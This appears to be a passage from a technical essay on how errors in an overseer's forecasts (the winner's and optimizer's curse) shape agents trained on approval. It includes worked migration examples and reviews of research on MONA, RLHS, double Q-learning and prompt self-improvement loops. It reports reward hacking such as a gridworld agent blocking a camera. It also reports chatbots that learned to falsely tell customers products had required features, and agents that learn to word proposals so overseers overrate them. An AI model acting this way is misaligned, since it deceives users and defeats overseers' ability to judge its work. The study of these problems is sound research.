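In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) construct a simple case in which a nearly perfect record leads to the worst possible choice. Their case is abstract, but it fits the migration well. Let t be the load that the agent puts on the old database server, from 0 for idle to 1 for full capacity. Suppose the chance of finishing by Monday rises linearly from 0% at t = 0 to 100% at some load t₀ close to 1. Beyond t₀ the server starts to fail, and the chance falls linearly to 0% at full capacity.

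The overseer has unlimited records of past migrations, spread evenly over all loads, with no noise in them. From these the overseer fits the rule "chance = βt" by least squares, which gives

β = E[t × chance] / E[t²] = 100 × (1 + t₀) / 2

This line rises all the way to t = 1, so the agent picks full capacity. The forecast there is β, and the true value is 0.

| Load t₀ at which the chance peaks | Root-mean-square error on past migrations | Forecast at full capacity | True value at full capacity |
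|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18.0 | 95 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 5.8 | 99.5 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 1.8 | 99.95 | 0 |

Moving t₀ closer to 1 makes the error on past migrations as small as you like. The forecast for the selected action then approaches 100, but the action's true value is zero. Regret is also 100 points, since a load of t₀ would have guaranteed success, and any load other than zero would have been better than the one the agent chose. More data wouldn't help, because the overseer already has an unlimited amount, and a colleague who fitted the same rule to fresh records would get the same line.

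A cliff this steep is unusual, as Bastani and colleagues admit. They needed one because their example has only one dimension, so the error could not go unnoticed anywhere else. Real decisions depend on many features, which combine in far more ways than any set of past cases can cover. For example, an overseer might have a good record with large tables and with old export tools but have hardly ever seen an agent combine the two.

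A second construction shows that the problem can persist even when the true relationship is one the model could learn. Each person is assigned to location A or B. The outcome at either location is bx plus noise, where x is a characteristic of the person with a standard normal distribution. Nearly everyone in the past data went to B, so the data can't distinguish an effect of x everywhere from an effect of x only at B. Ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large coefficients, splits the effect equally between these two explanations. The model then correctly predicts bx at B but predicts bx/2 at A.

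For anyone with a negative x, A now looks better by b|x|/2. The predicted gain from sending those people to A averages b/(2√(2π)), about 0.2b per person, but the real gain is zero. The mistake does no harm here because the locations are equally good. But if B were slightly better for everyone, the model would still send the people with the most negative x to A, and they would be worse off.

Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to American cities to see how much this matters in a realistic problem. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and coauthors had proposed predicting each refugee's chance of employment in each location and choosing the assignment with the highest predicted total. In the simulation, employment depended on the refugee and the location, but each location affected every refugee's chances equally. Since every location was filled to capacity, all assignments had the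 same expected employment rate, so any reported gain would be spurious.

The researchers trained each prediction model on 33,000 simulated refugees placed at random in 43 locations. An optimizer then used the model's predictions to assign another 1,000 refugees, and the researchers estimated the improvement from the same predictions. They repeated this 250 times for each of three types of model. For all three, the estimates showed gains that didn't exist. With gradient-boosted trees, the type used in the 2018 study, the estimated gain was around 60%, while published estimates for refugee matching ranged from 22% to 75%. Retraining the models on resampled data reduced the overestimate for the boosted trees, though a large part remained, and didn't reduce it for a penalized logistic regression.

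This shows that the evaluation method can report large gains when there are none, but not that refugee matching fails in practice. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) responds by reanalyzing the real data with inverse probability weighting. This method uses only the refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to go there. Because it relies on actual outcomes, it doesn't inherit the prediction model's errors.

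In the 2018 data, 33.7% of refugees had found work, and the prediction model predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points. Inverse probability weighting gave an estimate of 14.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8. Two methods that combine predictions with actual outcomes gave 9.6 and 10.8 points. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse didn't produce the original result. They suggest that their models may have understated the differences between locations, which would offset the effect of selection. The estimates support their conclusion, but the intervals are wide enough that a substantial part of the predicted gain could still be illusory.

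Bastani and colleagues use the term "medium data" for situations with enough past cases to train a model that passes the usual accuracy tests, but too few to check the particular decisions it recommends. An overseer of an AI agent is likely to be in a similar position. They may have a long and good forecasting record, but mostly for actions that agents used to take, and the action with the highest forecast may be one that no agent has tried.

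## How optimism and pessimism in forecasts become learned behaviour

An agent receives thousands of the overseer's forecasts during training. Some errors in those forecasts turn into habits while others have no effect on the agent, depending mostly on whether the error differs between the actions available in the same situation.

### Errors that cancel

Write the forecast for action a in state s as

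V(s, a) = μ(s, a) + b(s, a) + ε

Here b is the overseer's bias for that action and ε is the noise. If b is the same for every action in the state, it can be written b(s), and it doesn't change which action has the highest forecast.

Policy-gradient training, the standard way of changing a policy with rewards, gives the same answer. The algorithm samples an action and moves the policy in the direction that makes this action more likely, ∇ log π(a|s), by an amount proportional to the reward. On average, a uniform bias adds this to the update:

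Σ_a π(a|s) b(s) ∇ log π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ 1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π ∇ log π = ∇π, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities always sum to 1. The extra reward reinforces every action equally, but the actions can't all become more likely because their probabilities must still sum to 1.

In the data migration, the overseer's errors were −4 for the rehearsal, −3 for the comparison script and +14 for copying the largest table at once. If the overseer had been in a better mood and added 10 points to all three forecasts, the average reward would have risen from 64.3 to 74.3, and copying at once would still have been 5.7 points above the average. The damage comes from the 18-point difference between the errors for copying at once and for the rehearsal.

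The noise, ε, also drops out of the average update, because it averages zero for each action. It makes training slower and less steady, but the agent learns nothing lasting when an overseer overrates a step one time and underrates it the next. Best-of-n doesn't average out the noise, because it acts on a single set of scores. Averaging doesn't remove a frozen reward model's errors either, because they are all part of b.

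A bias can also look uniform when it isn't. If an overseer is too hopeful about every plan involving the new database, but only some of the proposed steps lead to such plans, the error inflates approval for those steps only. Under MONA, the approval for an action depends on the prospects it leads to, so optimism about a later situation becomes optimism about any action that leads to it.

### How much an error changes the odds

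Developers often train a policy with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. A common penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy then maximizes

Σ_a π(a) V(a) − β Σ_a π(a) log[π(a) / π_ref(a)]

Setting the derivative for each action to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, shows that log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] equals V(a)/β plus a constant that is the same for every action. So the trained policy is proportional to π_ref(a) exp(V(a)/β). The constant disappears when you compare two actions, a and a′, and a uniform bias disappears with it:

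π(a)/π(a′) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(a′) × exp(Δμ/β) × exp(Δb/β)

Δμ is the difference between the true values of the two actions, and Δb is the difference between their biases. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the overseer overrates one action by 0.5 relative to another of equal value, a penalty of strength β = 0.1 lets the odds of the overrated action against the other grow by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. If the reference policy took the overrated action once for every hundred times it took the other, the trained policy would take the overrated action more often.

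The next table shows the formula applied to two steps, copying the table at once and rehearsing first, with percentages written as fractions. The true difference is −0.12, and the difference in bias is 0.18 if we assume the overseer's errors are persistent. The reference policy proposes the two steps equally often.

| Penalty strength β | Odds of copying at once, with accurate forecasts | Factor due to bias | Odds with the overseer's forecasts |
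|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 to 3.3 | 6 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.02 | 1 to 403 | 8,100 | 20 to 1 |

With a weak penalty, the agent almost stops taking the action that the forecasts rank lower. This helps when the ranking is correct, but here the lower-ranked action is the better one.

The formula describes a policy at the end of successful training, but training can only reinforce actions that the agent sometimes takes. In one run of their loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally flipped the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded the agent for mentioning the applicant's nationality instead of penalizing the agent for this. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still didn't mention nationality openly, though it kept hinting at it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before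 training, so the mistaken reward had little of that behaviour to reinforce. A greatly overrated action can therefore be harmless for a long time, until something makes the agent try it.

### When uniform optimism matters

Uniform errors cancel only if they apply to every option. Suppose the migration agent can also stop and hand the job to the company's staff, and the company has fixed the reward for this at 70. None of the agent's three steps is worth that much, so it ought to hand over. But if the overseer overrates all three by 5 points, the forecast for the rehearsal is 73, and the agent carries on. Uniform pessimism causes the opposite mistake. If handing over is worth only 65 and the overseer underrates every step by 5 points, the forecast for the rehearsal is 63, and the agent hands over when it should carry on.

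This can go wrong even if the overseer has no bias. In the earlier model of the migration, the highest of three forecasts averages about 72, but the step with that forecast is worth only about 66 on average. If stopping and handing over has a known value of 69, an agent that compares this with the highest forecast will usually carry on, though it should usually stop. In this model, the optimizer's curse can make a step look better than stopping when it isn't, but it doesn't change which of the three steps is best.

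Finishing a task is another option that the overseer may value differently. The Camera Dropbox gridworld that Farquhar and colleagues used has a 4×4 board with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, for at most 50 moves. If a camera sees a box go in, the episode ends. For an agent one push away from finishing, pushing the box in is worth 0.99, while stepping away, coming back and then pushing is worth 0.97.

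Now suppose the overseer overrates every unfinished position by 0.1. The push still earns 0.99, because it leaves no unfinished position to overrate, while stepping away earns 1.07. A short-sighted agent will step away, come back and step away again until the moves run out. Overrating by anything more than 0.02 is enough to cause this, and an error that small would be hard to notice in an overseer's forecasts.

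### The hot stove effect

An agent that learns from outcomes tends to correct its overestimates but keep its underestimates. Suppose the migration agent knows that its usual export tool is worth 60 points, and it tries a new one. It judges the new tool by the average of its results so far, and individual results vary around the tool's true value with a standard deviation of 10 points. Once that average falls below 60, the agent goes back to the usual tool for good, so it gets no further results that could correct an underestimate.

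If the new tool is worth 55, its first result is above 60 about 31% of the time. The agent then keeps using it, and the average falls until the agent drops it. If the new tool is worth 65, its first result is below 60 just as often, but the agent then never uses it again and so never corrects the underestimate.

Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on one again, or on a cold one. The effect makes learners cautious about anything risky or unfamiliar, because one bad result can be enough to stop them trying it again.

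Much of this asymmetry disappears when outcomes never enter the reward, because overestimates last as long as underestimates. The hot stove effect at least keeps an ordinary agent from persisting with a bad action, but an agent trained with MONA lacks that protection.

Overestimates are easier to discover than underestimates. If the agent takes an overrated step and records go missing, somebody notices, but nobody finds out that a rehearsal would have gone well if the agent never proposes one. An overseer who revises the forecasts between training runs will therefore find plenty of reasons to lower some of them and few reasons to raise others. After enough rounds, most of the large errors left would be underestimates.

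The overseer can reconsider an action without the agent having to take it, by asking a colleague or trying it themselves. But the agent will have learned to avoid an underrated action, so raising the forecast later only helps if the agent still tries that action occasionally. A penalty for diverging from a reference policy helps, because a relative underestimate of 0.5 at β = 0.1 divides the odds of the agent taking the action by 148 but doesn't reduce them to zero. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a strong habit can be reversed. They started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and with accurate approval the agent learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as one starting from scratch.

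Pessimism can still keep an agent from learning good actions. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn such a move, because the overseer wouldn't have approved it. AlphaGo could learn it because its reward, winning the game, was correctly specified.

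Underrating every option can do less harm. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval of an action equals the value of taking it and then continuing as an imperfect expert would, an agent that maximizes approval does at least as well as the expert. These forecasts are often lower than what the best continuation could achieve, and never higher, but the agent can still improve on the expert by choosing the action with the highest forecast at each step. It misses plans that would succeed only if someone more skilled than the expert carried them out.

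### Errors the agent learns to cause

The errors discussed so far existed before the agent responded to them. An agent can also learn to describe its proposals in a way that makes the overseer misjudge them. If a confident paragraph about backups raises a forecast by 0.5 without changing the migration, the odds formula applies to writing the paragraph as it does to any other overrated action.

Induced errors are likely to be worse, for two reasons. An error about copying large tables matters only when there is a large table to copy, whereas a persuasive way of writing can raise the forecast for almost anything. An agent that varies its wording also has many more chances to find an overestimate than one that varies only the plan. MONA doesn't prevent induced errors. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't cure sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, because sycophancy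 needs only one step.

An agent can exploit an overseer's mistakes only if the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose an agent has to say whether pieces of code are correct, and the overseer misjudges one in ten of them. If the mistakes are random, nobody can agree with the overseer more than 90% of the time on average, and an honest expert does as well as anyone. If the overseer instead misjudges exactly the code with long comments, an honest expert still agrees with it 90% of the time, but an agent that has learned to predict the overseer agrees 100% of the time.

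*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states this as a theorem. If an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent simulates the evaluator's judgment instead of reporting honestly. A second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If training does not favour one capable agent over another, it may then produce either an honest agent or a simulator. Real agents may fall short of the capability the first theorem assumes, and an honest agent that loses a little reward is still possible in practice. But the first theorem suggests that a more capable agent is a worse match for an overseer who makes predictable mistakes.

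In the clearest experiment on induced optimism, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *RLHS*) trained chatbots to advise customers. In their main setting, a simulated customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three options. Only the chatbot can see each product's features. The customer then buys one of the three or nothing.

The researchers define the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scores 1.

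The experiment compared two kinds of feedback. With immediate feedback, a larger language model playing the customer judged the conversation as soon as it ended, so it had to predict how the purchase would turn out. With hindsight feedback, the same model saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the feature, before judging the conversation. Each setting had 10,000 training comparisons and 1,200 test cases.

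The next table shows results for Llama-2-7B, a small chatbot from 2023. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the chatbot writes new answers throughout training and a reward model scores them. DPO trains the chatbot directly on a fixed set of compared answers. Satisfaction ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback and training method | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
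| Immediate, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, the ratings rose during training as the true utility fell. By the end, customers gave ratings near the top of the scale but were much worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight told the customer that none did.

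PPO did more harm than DPO with the same kind of feedback. You would expect this if the chatbot was finding new ways to raise the forecast, because with DPO it could only learn from answers already in the data. But this is one comparison on one small model, and the two methods differ in other ways.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. One version was trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Ten people used each version in each of ten shopping scenarios, choosing from a short list of questions with prepared answers. Right after the conversation, the immediate-feedback version got 3.74 on a five-point scale and the hindsight version got 3.69, so these ratings alone gave no reason to prefer the hindsight version. Once participants learned whether their purchases met the requirement, the immediate-feedback version's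 rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight version's was 3.71. The share who regretted buying, judged by whether they would return the product, was 64% with the immediate-feedback version and 23% with the hindsight version.

The training also modestly affected the models' performance on unrelated tests. On a benchmark that tests whether a model can spot made-up answers to questions, accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after immediate feedback and was 58% after hindsight feedback. The drop fits the idea that induced optimism is a general habit, but it could also have come from training a small model on a narrow task.

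Hindsight works here for much the same reason that uniform errors cancel. A simulated outcome can be wrong, but the simulator isn't given the chatbot's sales pitch, so its errors for a given purchase don't depend on what the chatbot said about the product. A more flattering description therefore raises the chatbot's reward only if it leads to a different purchase. The simulator doesn't need to be very good. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own much smaller model, true utility under PPO was 0.12, a little below the 0.18 reached with the large simulator.

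These numbers all come from one research group, and most of the customers were language models. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the version published in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference, makes the same case from the same three settings (shopping, restaurants and online courses). An independent replication with a current model would be more informative.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss this work and recommend the opposite. They warn that hindsight feedback can bring back multi-step reward hacking, as it did in their loan experiment. They prefer to keep forecasts as the reward and deal with single-step hacks in other ways. Both recommendations are reasonable, because the two groups' tasks differ in who controls the outcome. A chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, so the simulated outcome is a fair check on what it said. A migration agent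 that writes its own comparison script, however, can influence whether the migration appears to have worked. Hindsight feedback seems clearly better for short tasks with facts the agent can't alter, but it becomes riskier the more of the evidence the agent produces itself.

### Noisy and learned approval in a gridworld

Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of inaccurate forecasts in Camera Dropbox, where they could control the errors exactly. They computed a policy that pushes one box into the hole, as intended, and calculated the value of each position under that policy. They added normally distributed noise with mean zero to these values and used the result as approval. They varied the noise and the number of moves the agent optimizes over, from one (MONA) to the whole episode.

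With perfect forecasts, the one-move agent behaved as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera and score twice. As the forecasts became noisier, the one-move agent failed at the task more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some horizons performed strongly without hacking.

A one-move agent is so sensitive to forecast errors because the position after a move toward the goal is usually worth only 0.02 more than the position after a move away from it. The difference is two moves, each with a penalty of 0.01. Suppose the values of the two positions carry independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The worse move then looks better about 44% of the time, so the approval is only slightly more useful than chance. The noise averages zero over all positions, but the error at each position stays the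 same, so the agent learns to head for the overrated ones. A longer horizon presumably helps because it lets the agent take into account the full point for pushing a box in.

It is encouraging that rough forecasts can work, but the result has two limits. The researchers could find a good horizon because they could count the hacks, and someone who can't recognize a hack wouldn't know which horizon to choose. The noise also had no pattern that an agent could learn to produce, so the test covers errors an agent meets by chance, not errors it might induce. At a noise level of 0.9, close to the value of finishing the task, a MONA agent was worse at avoiding hacking than one with no approval, probably because such noisy approval leads some agents into camera-blocking positions by chance.

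In the original researchers' released results, an agent trained with ordinary PPO hacked 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time, while one trained with exact approval never hacked. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never hacked, but it succeeded only 11.9% of the time. This low rate could come from pessimism in the classifiers, noise in them or the short training run.

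Heath suggests that the learned overseer may have been too conservative, suppressing good behavior along with hacking. Because the classifiers supplied the whole reward and the agent optimized one move at a time, underrating every move equally would have cancelled out, and the agent would have learned the same thing as with accurate approval. Pessimism can explain the failure only if the classifiers underrated the moves that lead to the goal more than other moves.

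Noise in the classifiers is a plausible cause. They were simple logistic models trained on 512 examples, and they could easily misrank many moves when neighboring positions differ so little. Training the agent for longer wouldn't correct these errors, because the classifiers stay fixed.

But the short training run alone may explain the result, without any effect from the classifiers. If each of the 1,536 training steps is one move, the agent had time for only about 30 full-length episodes. Its average true return was −0.363, and an episode that runs out of moves without success scores −0.50. With 11.9% of episodes succeeding, an average this low fits an agent that mostly wandered until its moves ran out and occasionally got a box in late, which is about how an agent that had barely begun to learn would do.

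Short training seems the most likely main cause, but Heath's results can't separate it from the other two. Most of the configurations also had only one run, so some of the gap may be chance. The results lack a comparison with an agent trained on exact approval for the same 1,536 steps. If that agent also succeeded only about 12% of the time, the learned approval would not have measurably reduced success at that stage. If it did much better, the classifiers would be the cause, and longer training with them would show whether their errors permanently limit the agent or eventually lead it to the camera.

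## Checking the selected action with a second forecast

The optimizer's curse arises because the same forecast determines which action the agent takes and serves as the estimate of how good that action is. An overseer can instead use one forecast to choose the action and another to estimate its value, with the second coming from a forecaster whose errors are independent of the first's. The second forecast then has no upward bias. It's less clear that the agent takes better actions as a result.

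### Honest about the action, low for the best one

Suppose two overseers, A and B, both make unbiased forecasts, and their errors are independent. The agent takes the action i* with A's highest forecast. Knowing which action A rated highest tells you nothing about B's errors, so B's error for that action averages zero:

E[V^B_i*] = E[μ_i*] ≤ max_j μ_j

In *Self-correcting Q-Learning*, Zhu and Rigotti (2021) call A's highest forecast the single estimator and B's forecast for the same action the double estimator. On average, the double estimator equals the true value of the action the agent takes. It tends to underestimate the value of the best available action, because A's highest forecast is sometimes for a worse action, and the average shortfall equals the average regret.

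In the model of the data migration, where σ and τ are both 10 points and the true values average 60, B could score only the step that A's forecasts select. Alternatively, B could score all three steps, and the agent would choose the step with the highest average of the two forecasts.

| Use of B's forecasts | Average forecast for the chosen step | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 66.0 |
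| Value the step that A's forecasts select | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Average with A's forecasts, then choose | 70.4 | 66.9 |

The best of the three steps is worth about 68.5 on average. Averaging forecasts brings the value the agent gets closer to that, but the chosen step's forecast is still inflated. Checking the chosen step with a second forecast removes the inflation but doesn't change which step the agent chooses.

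Checking can still improve a decision if the agent has an alternative of known value. Suppose again that handing the job to the company's staff is worth 69 points. An agent that carries on whenever A's highest forecast exceeds 69 does only about 0.2 points better on average than one that always hands the job over. If it instead carries on only when B's forecast for A's chosen step exceeds 69, it does about 1 point better.

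B's forecast is unbiased only as long as it isn't used to select actions. If the agent keeps submitting proposals until B's forecast for one exceeds 70, that forecast is inflated too. The same happens if B's forecast becomes the reward in training, since the agent then learns to take actions that B overrates.

### Overestimation in Q-learning

Reinforcement learning researchers came to this remedy through an algorithm in which the curse compounds. In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. When the action brings a reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) a little toward the target

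r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The target contains the algorithm's own estimates for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. Those estimates contain errors, so their maximum is too high on average. The inflated target raises Q(s, a), which then enters the targets for the states that lead to s.

Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described the problem in 1993. They showed that if the errors are uniform between −ε and ε, each target can be too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, where m is the number of actions. With ten equally good actions and ε = 1, the maximum is 0.82 too high on average. If every state is like this, training eventually settles on an inflation B that satisfies B = γ(B + 0.82), because each target includes the next state's inflation as well as the error from taking the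 maximum. For γ = 0.99, B is about 81, roughly a hundred times the error from a single maximum.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove a bound that doesn't depend on where the errors come from. Suppose m actions have the same true value, the errors in one set of estimates add up to zero, and their mean square is C, which is greater than zero. Then the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least

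√(C/(m − 1))

To prove this, call the bound D and suppose every error is below D. At most m − 1 of the errors can be positive, since they add up to zero without all being zero. If k are positive, they add up to less than kD, and their squares add up to less than kD². The negative errors have the same total size, so their squares add up to less than (kD)². All the squares together therefore add up to less than k(k + 1)D², which is at most mC because k is at most m − 1. But the squares must add up to mC, so at least one error must reach D.

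With three actions and C = 100, the highest estimate is at least 7.1 points too high. Errors of 7.1, 7.1 and −14.1 give this minimum. The bound shrinks as m grows, but only because it describes this unusual pattern, in which all but one of the errors are equal. For independent normal errors, the overestimate grows with m, as κ_m does.

Unlike the optimizer's curse theorem, which concerns an average over many sets of forecasts, this theorem holds for every set that meets its conditions, even if the errors are not independent or random. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a polynomial for each of ten equally valuable actions to exact values at a few states. The ten curves differ between those states because each is fitted to a different set of them, and at almost every state the highest curve is above the true value. A more flexible polynomial can pass through every known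 value, but in their example it makes the overestimate worse elsewhere.

An agent trained with one-step approval avoids the compounding because its reward is the overseer's forecast, and no maximum over those forecasts goes into later ones. Selection therefore inflates the chosen action's forecast only once. But if the forecaster is itself a model trained by bootstrapping, its forecasts may already contain overestimation accumulated over many steps. That overestimation would act like any other bias in the reward, and would matter wherever it differed between actions.

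### Double Q-learning

Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning in 2010. The algorithm keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and uses each new experience to update only one of them, chosen at random. If it picks Q₁, the update has three steps:

1. Find the action a* that has the highest value in the next state according to Q₁.
2. Look up the value of a* in Q₂ and form the target r + γQ₂(s′, a*).
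3. Move Q₁(s, a) a little toward that target.

When it picks Q₂, the roles are reversed. An action that Q₁ overrates is still likely to be chosen in the first step, but Q₂ learned from different experiences, so it isn't especially likely to overrate the same action.

The method became widely used after van Hasselt and colleagues adapted it to DQN, a neural network trained to play Atari games by Q-learning. DQN already kept an older copy of its network to stabilize training. In their version, Double DQN, the current network chooses the next action and the older copy estimates its value. DQN had overestimated its values in all 49 games they tested, and in two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates rose sharply.

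The median score rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. The effect varied widely between games. In Centipede the score dropped from 63% to 21%, and in Pong the original DQN played optimally despite overestimating slightly.

An older copy of a network tends to share the current network's errors. Double DQN uses such a copy to value the actions the current network selects, and in *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) it still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. The paper's algorithm trains two sets of estimates on different batches of experience and uses each to value the other's choices. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the games and scored higher in 47.

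Nagarajan and colleagues also varied how much the two sets of estimates had in common. In their standard version, the two share most of a network. Giving each its own network lowered the estimates further, often below the true values, but the typical score was 23% above Double DQN's, compared with 31% for the standard version. In a smaller test on 11 games, they also gave the separate networks separate stores of experience. This reduced overestimation again, but the agents played much worse. Each network presumably had too little experience to learn from, so the agents chose actions using worse estimates.

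*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, by Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), gives a small example in which an agent follows a bad policy but estimates that policy's value accurately. An agent in state s₀ can stay there for a reward of 1.1 or move to s₁, where it gets 1 now and at every later step. With γ = 0.99, moving is worth 100 and always staying is worth 110. At every update, the estimates have new random errors of up to 1 in either direction.

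Suppose the agent currently values s₀ at 100.16. Staying then looks worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16, or about 100.26, which is only 0.26 more than moving. With errors this large, the agent picks staying 62% of the time. A policy that stays 62% of the time is truly worth 100.16, so on average the update leaves the estimate unchanged. The agent values its own policy correctly but gets almost 10 points less than it could.

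The estimate 110 is also stable, and the agent always stays at that estimate. Ren and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, every such resting point of double Q-learning is the true value of some randomized policy. They compare the bad ones to saddle points, which slow an optimizer down but don't necessarily trap it forever.

### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested whether a second evaluation leads to better choices when a language model improves itself. Small Qwen models classified questions (the TREC data set), classified messages to a bank (Banking77) or solved school math problems (GSM8K). Each model began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, it saw four of its mistakes and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The program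 scored these on a fixed set of test items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction, a rule Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance.

They also scored the instructions on 600 held-out items, which played no part in the selection and so gave a nearly independent second measurement. In the main study, which they planned in writing before the first run, instructions chosen with 16 selection items ended up scoring an average of 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the held-out ones. With 256 selection items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

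Another method, select-then-confirm, splits the selection items in half. The loop picks the best new instruction using one half and keeps it only if it also beats the current one on the other half. The next table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points.

| Model size and task | Excess of selection score, greedy, 16 items | Same, 256 items | Held-out gain, greedy, 16 items | Same, 256 items | Held-out gain, select-then-confirm, 16 items |
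|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 | 15.8 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 7.6 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −2.3 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Over all 32 pairs of runs with 16 items, select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.2. The data don't rule out a very small benefit, but on the 7B model select-then-confirm was worse in all eight pairs.

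This is surprising, because most rewrites after the first round were harmful. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. A rule that accepts fewer of them should help, and for single decisions it did. When they replayed individual decisions with 16 freshly drawn items, greedy acceptance lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, while select-then-confirm raised it by 0.06. With 128 items, the two rules had almost equal gains of 0.50 and 0.55 points.

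However, the confirming half is fresh only in the first round, because the loop then reuses the same items. An instruction that passed partly by luck therefore keeps its lucky score on both halves. With select-then-confirm and 16 items, the final selection score was still 10 to 17.5 points above held-out accuracy. Splitting the set also leaves only eight items for choosing an instruction, which makes the choice noisier.

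Greedy acceptance may also be more cautious over a whole run than it looks, because every later rewrite has to beat the current instruction's lucky score on the reused items. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. In one exploratory comparison, they removed it by drawing new items every round. The loop then accepted twice as many rewrites but gained 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when it reused items. This is weak evidence, because there were only three runs of each kind and the new items also changed which mistakes the model was shown. But it suggests that an inflated score for the current instruction can sometimes protect against bad replacements.

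Fresh items worked much better for reporting progress. In 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops' reported gains were too high by 10.8 points on average. Hu and Tang scored the first instruction and the current one on 64 items the loop had never used. Estimating the gain from these scores removed the average bias and cut the typical (root-mean-square) error from 15.5 points to 5.7. It took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop had already run on its candidates. The real gain averaged only 6.2 points, though, so 64 items are too few to tell whether a particular run made modest progress.

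The problem also occurs with a competent starting instruction and a newer model. When Qwen3.5-4B started with such an instruction and 16 selection items, the loops' reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the changes on the held-out items were −1.5 and +0.2.

Results from GEPA, a published tool for improving instructions, help explain when more accurate scores lead to better choices. GEPA keeps generating new candidate instructions as it runs. After 2,250 evaluations on TREC, it reported a gain of 45.0 points with 16 validation items, but the real gain was 18.5. With 256 items, it reported a gain of 17.0, and the real gain was 19.0. The larger set made the reported gain much more accurate but barely changed the real gain, because each candidate took far more evaluations to score, leaving GEPA with 9 candidates to choose from instead of 91.

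MIPROv2 writes its list of candidate instructions at the start, so evaluating them on a larger set doesn't reduce the number of candidates. Its real gain on TREC rose from 5.8 points with 16 items to 11.4 with 256. On Banking77, where the candidates barely differed, the larger set made little difference. More evaluation therefore improves the choice when the list already contains good candidates, but it can be better to use the same effort to find more of them.

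All the loops in these experiments edited instructions for models of at most 7 billion parameters, on tasks with known answers. An agent that changes its own code or memory could behave differently.

### Choosing with the later test in mind

A second evaluation that comes after the choice can reject a bad policy but can't supply a better one. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) makes this objection to existing corrections for the winner's curse and proposes accounting for the later evaluation while choosing the policy.

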